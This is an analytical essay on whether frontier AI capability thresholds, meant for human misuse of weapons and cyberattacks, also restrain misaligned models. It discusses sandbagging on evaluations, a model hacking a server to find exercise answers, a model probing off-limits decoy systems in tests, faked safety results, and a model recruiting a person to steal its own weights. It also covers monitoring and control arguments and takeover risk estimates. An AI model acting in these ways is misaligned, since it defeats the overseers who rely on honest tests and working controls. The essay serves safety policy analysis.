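# Whether Actor-Agnostic Capability Thresholds Already Cover Misaligned AI Systems

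## What capability thresholds are and what it means to cover a misaligned model

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer, or a law, requires extra safeguards or a halt. For instance, a company might promise that if its model can break into well-defended computer networks unaided, it will hold the model back until certain protections are in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It sees the structure as mainly useful for risks that do not exist yet, because a company can commit early without paying for safeguards it does not need.

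Developers began to write such rules in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Around the same time, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each, and be ready to pause if those measures were missing. Sixteen companies agreed to a similar approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had counted twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree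 to set risk tiers by what a model can do.

Capability thresholds use a model's abilities as an imperfect proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares them with thresholds based on risk itself and on the computing power used in training. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. US aviation regulators use a threshold of this kind, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate AI risks that reliably. Training compute is easy to measure but a very poor guide to danger. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

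### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks are a good example because a model has since crossed the higher of their two levels. The rules are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fits the systems the company is building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anyone quoting the April 2025 wording should date it and check which version is in force.

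A threshold starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead, step by step, to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its threat model for cyberattacks is roughly that attackers are now limited by the need to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it and carry out the intrusion. A model that did all this would remove those limits, and attacks could multiply until they upset the balance between offence and defence. With a still more capable model, a single actor might hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

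OpenAI derives two capability levels from that account. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a capability level. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower tests, such as attacks by human experts or trials by outside evaluators. To find the most the model can do, testers use its highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available software for letting it use tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way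 to draw the ability out. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, so a test score alone does not determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its model Astra had performed strongly enough in preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the model had met that level. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, the evidence included Astra discovering two zero-days while chaining exploits together and escaping a browser's protections to run commands on a victim's machine.

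The last part of a threshold is the response it requires. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and must protect the model against theft during development. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development. A threshold of this kind is a trigger, which lets a company use a model above it once specified safeguards are in place, whereas a ceiling bars anyone from developing or using such a model at all. The Critical level of April 2025 had elements of both, because OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient and undertook to halt further development until it had. In practice, OpenAI has treated the level as a trigger. It paused one kind of training for about two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, then released Astra on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026)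 describes as significantly strengthened protections.

### Misuse, misalignment and the safeguards for each

The actor in the threat model above is a criminal or a hostile state. Misuse is harm done by someone who uses a model for a harmful purpose. The standard measure of misuse is uplift, which is how much better that person does at the harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. If a gang needs a month to break into a hospital's network alone but only a week with the model's help, it has received uplift. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, according to the Frontier Model Forum, starts its assessments from a fixed baseline of 2023.

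A misaligned model pursues aims its developer and user did not intend, or pursues intended aims by means they forbid. The second kind of misalignment covers many cases and doesn't require the model to have a hidden plan. For example, if an engineer tells a model to get a good score on a difficult exercise, the model might pursue that aim by breaking into another company's server, without being asked to, because the answers might be there.

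OpenAI plans separately for a malicious user who "can leverage the model" and a misaligned model that causes the harm autonomously. Misuse safeguards target the people using the model. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers that flag harmful requests, account bans, and vetting customers before granting access. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Misalignment safeguards target the model's own conduct. People or other software monitor what it does, a human approves risky steps, and engineers limit its internet access, passwords and permissions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's new monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, requires roughly 20% extra computing.

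Where a model is used matters as well as who uses it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. This use can be heavy, and employees may have the model writing code and running experiments on the company's systems long before any customer sees it.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability threshold concerns what a model is able to do, which is different from what it tends to do, often called its "propensity". A locksmith, for example, can open your front door without being inclined to. Much of the worry about misaligned AI is about propensity, so a test of ability alone can look like the wrong tool.

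In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model with the more dangerous ability behaved better than a less capable one. The company gave its models difficult tasks to see whether they would try to access systems that were off limits. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra stayed within its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not placed at the Critical level, tried to get into decoy targets in 56% of comparable runs without the safeguards it has in public use. The test covered only one kind of temptation, and a model that passes it may still stray in a different setting. Tendencies are generally harder to establish than abilities, because testers know a model can break into a hardened system once it has done so, but even a hundred well-behaved runs do not show how it will behave in the next situation.

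Ability tests have an advantage that people who worry about misalignment sometimes understate. If a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, it matters little for that risk whether it tends to attempt one. OpenAI accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the grounds for judging that a misaligned model may be safe enough. A cautious rule can also assume the worst about tendency and restrict every model above a certain ability. The rules leave some room for tendency. According to METR, the European code lets companies add it to their risk tiers but does not require them to. OpenAI refers to "ability and propensity" in two areas that it studies but has not set thresholds for, one of which is a model undermining the safeguards placed on it.

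### Why weapons and cyberattacks came first

The company policies that METR surveyed focus mainly on three threat models: biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some developers cover more than these three. Google DeepMind has a set of levels for misalignment, and xAI and Naver list loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

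People have released nerve agents and shut down hospitals with malicious software, so experts know how such attacks lead to disaster and which steps are hard. The Frontier Model Forum says that chemical, biological and cyber threats have historical precedents, whereas autonomous behaviour by AI systems is "entirely novel" and has no established methods of assessment. It also says that these frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than safety rules in other industries do. Aviation safety, for example, is mostly about unintended failures.

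The other reason is that some abilities are easier to test. A tester can find out in an afternoon or a week whether a model can break into a practice network. Measurability is one of OpenAI's five conditions for giving a danger its own thresholds. The others are that the harm has a plausible path, is severe, could not already be brought about with existing tools, and is either immediate or irreversible. In April 2025, the company moved two abilities that bear directly on misaligned AI to a list for further research, because their threat models were not yet mature enough. These were a model's ability to act over long periods without human direction and its ability to survive and copy itself. Familiarity does not explain why most developers set thresholds for automated AI research, which has no precedent. They presumably do so because they can measure research output.

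The best-developed thresholds were designed around human attackers, but the models they now apply to can act for long stretches on their own. Developers and lawmakers can either write separate rules for misaligned AI or rely on the rules they have. The argument for relying on existing rules is that they already restrict any model too dangerous to give to a criminal, whoever would do the harm. This argument requires thresholds to be actor-agnostic, meaning that they are defined by what the model can do, whether a person or the model itself directs it. OpenAI's general description suggests that its thresholds are actor-agnostic, because it covers dangerous acts that a model could either "help someone do" or "do on its own". But the "or" means that a particular threshold could describe only the help.

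### Five questions to put to a threshold

To say that a threshold covers a misaligned model is to make several claims, and some can be true of a threshold when others are false. Five questions separate these claims, roughly in the order they arise when a threshold is applied.

1. Does the threshold describe the model's own ability? "Can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help" is a statement about the model. "Makes an unskilled attacker much more successful" is a statement about a person holding a tool, and a model could do badly on it, because it explains things poorly, say, and still be a capable attacker itself.

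2. Can the test result be trusted? Testers ordinarily assume that a model is trying. A misaligned one might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and then a well-worded cyber threshold would never take effect.

3. Do the required safeguards restrain the model? Vetting customers and banning abusive accounts does nothing about an attack that no customer requested. Watching the model's actions and limiting what it can reach might stop one.

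4. Do they apply before release? Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot get at, so rules about misuse naturally start at release. A misaligned model can attack something during training, during testing or while employees use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has the company strengthening its monitoring and containment "across all stages of the training process", which is an admission that release is too late a point to begin.

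5. Does the harm fall within the threshold's categories? Cyber thresholds concern cyberattacks. A model that quietly falsified its developer's safety research could do great damage with no hacking skill at all, and no cyber test would register it.

A "no" to any of these questions leaves a gap, and fixing one gap doesn't fix the others. Better tests, for example, don't help if the safeguards they lead to are all aimed at customers. The questions also have to be asked separately for each threshold. In the same April 2025 framework, OpenAI's guidelines for High cyber ability call for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, while its guidelines for High biological ability list security controls and misuse safeguards but not misalignment safeguards.

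## The argument that one threshold covers both human misuse and a misaligned model

The argument for relying on existing thresholds has four steps.

1. Nobody can cause mass harm without the means to do it.
2. When AI makes mass harm possible, the decisive means are abilities of the model, such as finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them.
3. Those abilities are the same whoever directs them, whether that is a criminal, a hostile state or the model itself.
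4. So a limit on those abilities limits the harm from all of them.

Anyone who accepts the fourth step can argue that misaligned AI needs no separate rule. Suppose a law bars models that can break into a power company's control systems unaided. Saboteurs would then have no such model to use, and there would be no such model to attack the company on its own. The law would cover both threats even if lawmakers had only saboteurs in mind.

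In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) consider the means, motive and opportunity of both misbehaving models and malicious employees. In those terms, the argument for a single threshold is that a rule about means makes it unnecessary to ask about motive.

The first step of the argument is the least open to doubt. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

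The second step fits cyberattacks better than other harms. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the means as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, staff or materials, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A model can supply most of the rungs for a cyberattack because the whole operation happens online, but for uranium enrichment it can explain the process without being able to supply the centrifuges. That limitation supports the argument, because a model acting alone has only its own rungs, while a skilled person using the model has both sets. A threshold strict enough for the person should therefore usually be strict enough for the model.

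One exception is models used inside AI companies. Delaney and colleagues note that these models often have access to the companies' private code and to the systems that train and test other models. A model with that access might do serious damage with far less hacking skill than an outsider would need.

The third step is true of any one ability, but the two actors need different sets of abilities. Delaney and colleagues list the evidence of means that a company should report. For malicious employees, the list includes uplift over public models, biological, chemical and cyber ability, and how well the model resists attempts to talk it out of its refusals. For a misbehaving model, the list also includes cyber ability, but adds skill at AI research, the ability to tell a test from real use, and the ability to reason in ways that people can't read. A misaligned model under supervision probably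 needs to be good at deceiving its developer, while a criminal doesn't need the model to have that skill. For cyberattacks, this difference doesn't weaken the argument, because a stealthy model that can't hack still can't carry out the attack. It matters for harms that need stealth but not hacking, which weapons and cyber thresholds don't cover.

### Who defends it in print

The unqualified claim that weapons and cyber thresholds are enough to deal with misaligned AI is hard to find in print. Several works defend parts of it but generally don't reach that conclusion.

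The closest statement of this argument is in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that if a model is too weak at hacking to cause severe harm with a skilled human, it probably can't do so alone, even if it is misaligned, though it might be hiding its ability. This inference works in only one direction, for models below a threshold. For models above the threshold, the paper separates misuse from misalignment because the measures against a hostile person differ significantly from those against a hostile AI. It describes Google DeepMind's capability thresholds as part of the strategy against misuse, and has a second strategy for misalignment.

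Work on safety cases sets out the reasoning most fully. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One kind is the inability argument, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define as a claim that AI systems couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download them and remove every restriction. It works like this:

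- A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, lists the ways in which "users and/or AI systems" could cause a catastrophe.
- The testers design safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the listed strategies.
- They train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and check that it still fails. This is meant to bring out any ability the model has not shown.
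- They argue that the model won't pick up the abilities later, and that their list of strategies is about as good as one that a real attacker, or the model, would come up with.

The proxy tasks differ by actor. For a terrorist seeking a bioweapon recipe, the example task is answering more than half of a set of questions on the subject. For a model trying to survive and multiply on the internet, it is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For a model trying to steal a more powerful model, it is spotting weaknesses in a login system.

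An inability argument covers misaligned models if testers have identified and tested the model's own routes to harm. If a company tests only for the plans of terrorists and hackers, a model that fails every task can't help carry out those plans, but the results rule out harm the model might cause on its own only where its routes depend on the same tasks.

Other safety-case work follows the same pattern. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case in which the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) treats tests designed with misuse in mind as relevant to models that secretly pursue misaligned aims, which is much of the third step's claim. It also adds abilities that accounts of misuse usually leave out, such as convincingly faking the results of a safety evaluation.

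An inability claim can easily be broader than the argument for it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind's headline claim was that its model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The underlying argument dealt only with harm through scheming. Saying that a cyber threshold "covers misaligned AI" can be too broad in the same way, since at best the threshold covers cyberattacks by misaligned AI.

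Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". This is effectively an actor-agnostic threshold. But it differs from the thresholds now in force because the paper's list of dangerous abilities goes well beyond weapons and cyberattacks. It includes deception, long-term planning, awareness of being in a test, and the ability to break out and run copies elsewhere. Before a company deploys a model over this threshold, they ask for separate safeguards for the two actors, with very strong controls against human misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

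### What the argument has in its favour

The main attraction of a single threshold is that nobody has to determine a model's goals. Shah and colleagues explain that this is hard because a misaligned model may behave exactly as an aligned one would in order to pass the tests. Clymer and colleagues think it will probably take fundamental research advances to show that an advanced system capable of great harm won't cause it. They rate tests of dangerous capabilities as strong on both practicality and the confidence such tests could give.

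The forum post *DeepMind model evaluation for extreme risks*, a response to Shevlane and colleagues, goes further. It argues that tests of alignment can't provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, and that developers would do better to assume models are misaligned once dangerous abilities appear. This fits an actor-agnostic threshold well, because the assumption depends only on ability. The argument is less helpful to someone who wants no further rules, since the author would then impose controls on the model.

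Ability is also easier to test, whereas evaluating the risks from misalignment "may prove intractable", according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). This advantage is largest for hacking. In biology, even tests of ability can give mixed results. In one study reported by CSIS, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A threshold based on writing protocols could come into force years before one based on completing laboratory work.

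People can support a capability limit without agreeing on whether misaligned AI is a real risk. A legislator who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction can still vote to limit models' hacking ability because criminals could misuse it, and the limit will also apply to a misaligned model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor seem likely to support this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but they expect the defences that society needs against misuse to protect against misalignment too. An email filter, for example, can catch a phishing message whether a fraudster or a model sent it.

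However, the defences they have in mind are all outside the model, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure. They oppose restricting what models can do, partly because defenders need those abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers do. A follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, objects that trying to keep powerful AI out of circulation "relies on a single chokepoint". This objection is stronger against a threshold meant to cover both risks, because a company that sets it too high or misjudges a model loses its protection against criminals and against the model at the same time. So the argument for a single threshold can win over people who doubt misalignment only if they already accept capability limits as a way to stop criminals.

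These advantages also fade as models improve. Delaney and colleagues say that safety arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken over time. Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments their lowest rating for how well they extend to very powerful systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. This change is well under way for cyberattacks, where OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level.

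### Capability as a proxy for misalignment risk

Defenders of capability thresholds can also argue for them without assuming that criminals and misaligned models need the same abilities. If misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, a capability threshold will take effect at roughly the time misalignment starts to matter, whatever risk it was meant to address.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect this. Redwood studies how to use AI models safely when they may be working against their developers.

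The first reason is that more capable models are more likely to be badly misaligned. They can do more reasoning that people can't read, and Redwood expects their abilities to come increasingly from training methods that make misalignment likelier. Second, companies use more capable models more, with wider permissions and less checking. A person now often reviews a model's work where mistakes would be serious, but companies will be tempted to drop the review once the model is productive enough. Third, a more capable model that works against its developer is more likely to succeed at weakening computer security, distorting safety research or escaping the company's control.

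Redwood's author attaches rough guesses to three levels of ability, each for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment:

| What the AI systems can do | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI research threefold | 0.25% |
| Speed up AI research tenfold | 5% |
| Fully automate AI research | 25% |

The author calls the numbers very uncertain, and they are one person's judgement rather than measurements. How the risk rises matters more than the exact values. It rises a hundredfold over a range of abilities that companies are trying to cross quickly, so it would matter a great deal if a threshold took effect slightly late.

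That table measures ability at AI research, but the best-developed thresholds are for weapons and cyberattacks. A cyber threshold works as a proxy only to the extent that other abilities improve along with hacking skill. CSIS says that models become more dangerous at different rates in different domains, and that cyber ability has improved fastest because developers can easily check, and so reward, success at coding. A cyber threshold will therefore probably take effect earlier than a biological one for the same series of models. That makes it a better early warning of misalignment, but only because of how companies happen to train models.

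Capability as a proxy for risk also misses differences between equally capable models. Redwood thinks that much depends on whether a model still reasons in text that people can follow. Two models could get the same score on a hacking test, but the one with hidden reasoning would be more worrying. Between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable hacker stayed within its task more reliably, so a more capable model isn't always more likely to overstep. Capability is an imperfect proxy for any risk, but it seems to be a worse one for misalignment than for misuse.

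On balance, Redwood's reasoning is a good argument for using capability to decide when to start worrying about misalignment, but it doesn't support the idea that safeguards against criminals will then be enough. If misalignment becomes more likely as capability rises, misalignment safeguards matter more once a company's model crosses a threshold.

### Ceilings and triggers

The fourth step of the argument speaks of "a limit" on abilities, and whether it holds depends on the kind of limit.

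The argument works if the threshold is a ceiling, meaning that nobody may develop or use a model above a certain level of hacking ability. If everyone obeys, it makes no difference whether a person or the model would have directed an attack. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the claim a developer could then make, that the system couldn't cause serious harm however anyone changed or used it.

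The paper's contrasting example is a system that is capable of serious harm but "restricted from using those capabilities". A model above a trigger is in this situation, so all the protection comes from the restrictions. Whether the threshold covers a misaligned model depends on whether those restrictions would stop one.

Clymer and colleagues call the corresponding safety case a control argument, and their version covers both actors. The developer assumes that some users and some AI systems are following their best plan for causing a catastrophe, then shows that neither can get around the safeguards. In one example, a watchdog model checks the work of a second model that acts for a customer. The developer treats the customer and the second model as hostile, and needs a separate argument for trusting the watchdog. A company that tested its safeguards only against hostile customers would still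 need to test them against hostile models.

The thresholds that companies have promised are mostly triggers for mitigation. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

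Companies have commercial reasons to prefer triggers to ceilings, but the public has a reason too, because a ceiling on hacking ability would take that ability away from defenders. According to CSIS, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Ceilings also have a practical difficulty, because a developer usually learns that a model is above the ceiling by testing it, and by then the model exists. Shevlane and colleagues suggest studying weaker models first and delaying or pausing a training run if the results are worrying. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which means showing that a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. With a wide enough margin, a ceiling could cover both human misuse and a misaligned model in practice. Without one, it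 would not cover a misaligned model between training and the test result.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the kind of limit matters. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that in any year there is a 0.10 chance that some person tries to use a certain model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and a 0.02 chance that the model tries to carry one out itself. If the model is below the threshold, neither attempt succeeds. If it is above the threshold and has no safeguards, assume that every attempt succeeds. The yearly risk is then about 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. (Adding the two slightly overcounts years in which both happen. If the attempts are independent, the exact figure is 0.118.)

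With safeguards, the sum becomes

risk = *h* × (1 − *a*) + *m* × (1 − *b*)

where *h* is the chance that a person tries, *m* is the chance that the model tries, *a* is the share of human attempts that the safeguards stop, and *b* is the share of the model's attempts that they stop.

A ceiling brings the risk to zero if everyone obeys it and the tests are right. A trigger that requires only misuse safeguards, such as vetting customers and banning abusive accounts, leaves some risk. If those safeguards stop 95% of human attempts and none of the model's, the risk falls to 0.005 from humans plus 0.02 from the model, or 0.025.

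The company could fairly report that it had cut the risk by almost four fifths. But the model's share of the risk has risen from a sixth to four fifths. Even perfect misuse safeguards would leave a risk of 0.02. If the company adds misalignment safeguards that stop 80% of the model's attempts, the risk from the model drops to 0.004 and the total to 0.009.

The result depends heavily on the 0.02, the number people know least about. The table changes only that number.

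| Yearly chance that the model tries | Risk with no safeguards | Risk with misuse safeguards only | Model's share of that risk | Risk with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.006 | about 17% | 0.0052 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 80% | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.105 | about 95% | 0.025 |

Someone who believes the top row can reasonably say that the misuse safeguards have dealt with nearly all the risk. Misalignment safeguards would remove only 0.0008 more, while improving the misuse safeguards from 95% to 99% would remove 0.004. In the middle row, that improvement still removes 0.004, but misalignment safeguards remove 0.016. The two remove the same amount when the chance that the model tries is 0.005, or one in 200 a year. So people who disagree about whether a trigger needs misalignment safeguards may agree about everything except whether that chance is nearer to one in a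 thousand or one in fifty. The case for a ceiling doesn't depend on that chance, which is again the argument's first strength.

The calculation simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that a person using the model and the model acting alone become able to succeed at the same threshold. A skilled person could probably succeed with a weaker model, so the calculation overstates the model's share for models just above the threshold. It also treats the two kinds of attempt as separate, but Shah and colleagues describe a case in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the files that make up the trained model. Whoever held the weights could then run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, so both *a* and *b* would fall to zero.

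There is also no reason for *m* to stay the same from one model to the next. If Redwood Research is right that misalignment becomes more likely with capability, a company that keeps the same threshold and misuse safeguards while its models improve will move down the table. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one would raise its yearly risk from 0.025 to 0.105, even though its safeguards still stopped 95% of human attempts.

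## Whether the threshold describes the model or a human attacker

The calculation with invented numbers assumed that the same threshold applies to a person and a misaligned model. That is true only if the threshold measures what the model can do. Many thresholds, especially those for biological weapons, instead measure how much a model helps someone else.

Thresholds nearly always make "the model" the subject of the sentence, which can mislead readers when a human would carry out the attack. The High level for biology in OpenAI's April 2025 framework begins "The model can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance", but the novices who receive that assistance make the weapon. A quick check is to remove every person from the sentence and see whether it still describes a harmful act. No harmful act remains in the biology threshold once the novices are removed, while the framework's Critical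 level for cyberattacks is unchanged because the model works "without human intervention".

Uplift wording describes what a person could do with the model, while autonomy wording describes what the model could do itself, even if a person sets the goal. For example, a model also reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". The model does everything after receiving the goal, and a misaligned model would already have one.

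### How the companies word their thresholds

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it helps "novice" actors create known biological or chemical threats to a degree that the tools of 2021 could not. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

A model can reach the Critical threshold for biology in either of two ways. An expert could use it to develop a dangerous new agent, or the model, once connected to tools and equipment, could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model that explained everything badly could therefore still reach Critical by automating the process. The High threshold has no automation clause, so a model that could do nine tenths of the laboratory work by itself but was no use to a beginner would count as neither High nor Critical, though that combination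 is unlikely.

OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds refer to autonomy at both the High and Critical levels. A model can reach High by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains that High includes models able to develop working zero-day exploits. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, repeats the Critical wording almost exactly.

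OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, contains a second set of thresholds. Its biology tiers repeat the 2025 wording, but its middle cyber tier now requires a model to provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" through automation. On a strict reading, a model that automated attacks without benefiting any organisation would not qualify. OpenAI would probably not read it that way, since any model that automates attacks would help a small organisation that got hold of it. Still, the added wording defines the tier by whom the model helps rather than by what the model can do. The top cyber tier does not mention who benefits.

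Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. The higher one first describes the model, which must be able to stand in for the scarce human experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic then explains that a "well-resourced team" could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The upper level of a 2025 version, which METR quotes, covered help to "moderately resourced state programs". Both versions of the higher threshold describe people building the weapon, although the people differ.

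Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds are for weapons, one is for automated research, and one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so Anthropic doesn't rely on its weapons thresholds to cover misaligned models.

The Google DeepMind and Meta wording comes from 2025 documents, so newer versions may exist. In METR's quotation, Google DeepMind's weapons level concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", compared with a world without generative AI. The company classes its cyber level as a misuse level. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" particular scenarios. Its biological scenarios involve small cells of unskilled people or skilled groups with more resources. Its cyber scenarios include an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a well-protected company network. That scenario describes the model's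 work, but the threshold measures what the model adds for an attacker.

| Threshold | Who carries out the harmful act | What testers compare the model with | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological High | A novice with the model's help | Tools of 2021 | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biological Critical, expert clause | An expert with the model's help | Not stated | Uplift |
| OpenAI, biological Critical, automation clause | The model, connected to equipment | Nothing | Autonomy |
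| OpenAI, cyber High | The model | Existing bottlenecks | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | The model | Nothing | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, middle cyber tier for legal compliance | A small organisation using automation | Existing bottlenecks | Mixed |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Uplift |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Uplift |
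| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Uplift |
| Meta, biological and chemical (2025) | Groups of varying skill | What the model uniquely enables | Uplift |
| Meta, cyber (2025) | An attacker using automation | What the model uniquely enables | Mixed |

### How the tests follow the wording

A company's tests normally match the wording of its thresholds. OpenAI designs its evaluations to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model. The testers' methods depend on the access this attacker would have, so they may retrain the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights, because attackers could then do the same.

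In biology, OpenAI's experts write tests on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. These tests cover practical matters, such as how to fix a failed laboratory process, and estimate how much the model could help a person. OpenAI also tests what the model itself can do with tools, such as ordering ingredients online.

A model can answer questions well without helping its users much. According to CSIS, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2025 that leading models beat experts on a range of biology and chemistry tests. To learn whether the models help people, researchers have to study people using them.

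In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Everyone attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of the internet group.

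So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect on it. The researchers also estimated that the models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed at a task, or more than two and a half times as likely. This estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the analysis afterwards.

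This trial comes close to what OpenAI's High level describes, although the comparison group had the internet of 2025 rather than the tools of 2021. It measures what a person can do with a model, so it can't show what the model would have done on its own with a robotic laboratory and a budget.

AISI's cyber test has the model carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without a human attacker. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) did so in six of ten.

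The improvement could be luck, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. But a model that has finished a 32-step attack once without help is able to do it. One AI-assisted novice finishing the laboratory work would prove little about uplift, because about five people finished it with only the internet. Uplift is a comparison, so showing it takes a control group, many participants and weeks of laboratory work.

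Results from a test of the model alone are also easier to track over time, because anyone can rerun the test. OpenAI reported that its models' scores in capture-the-flag contests, where the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November.

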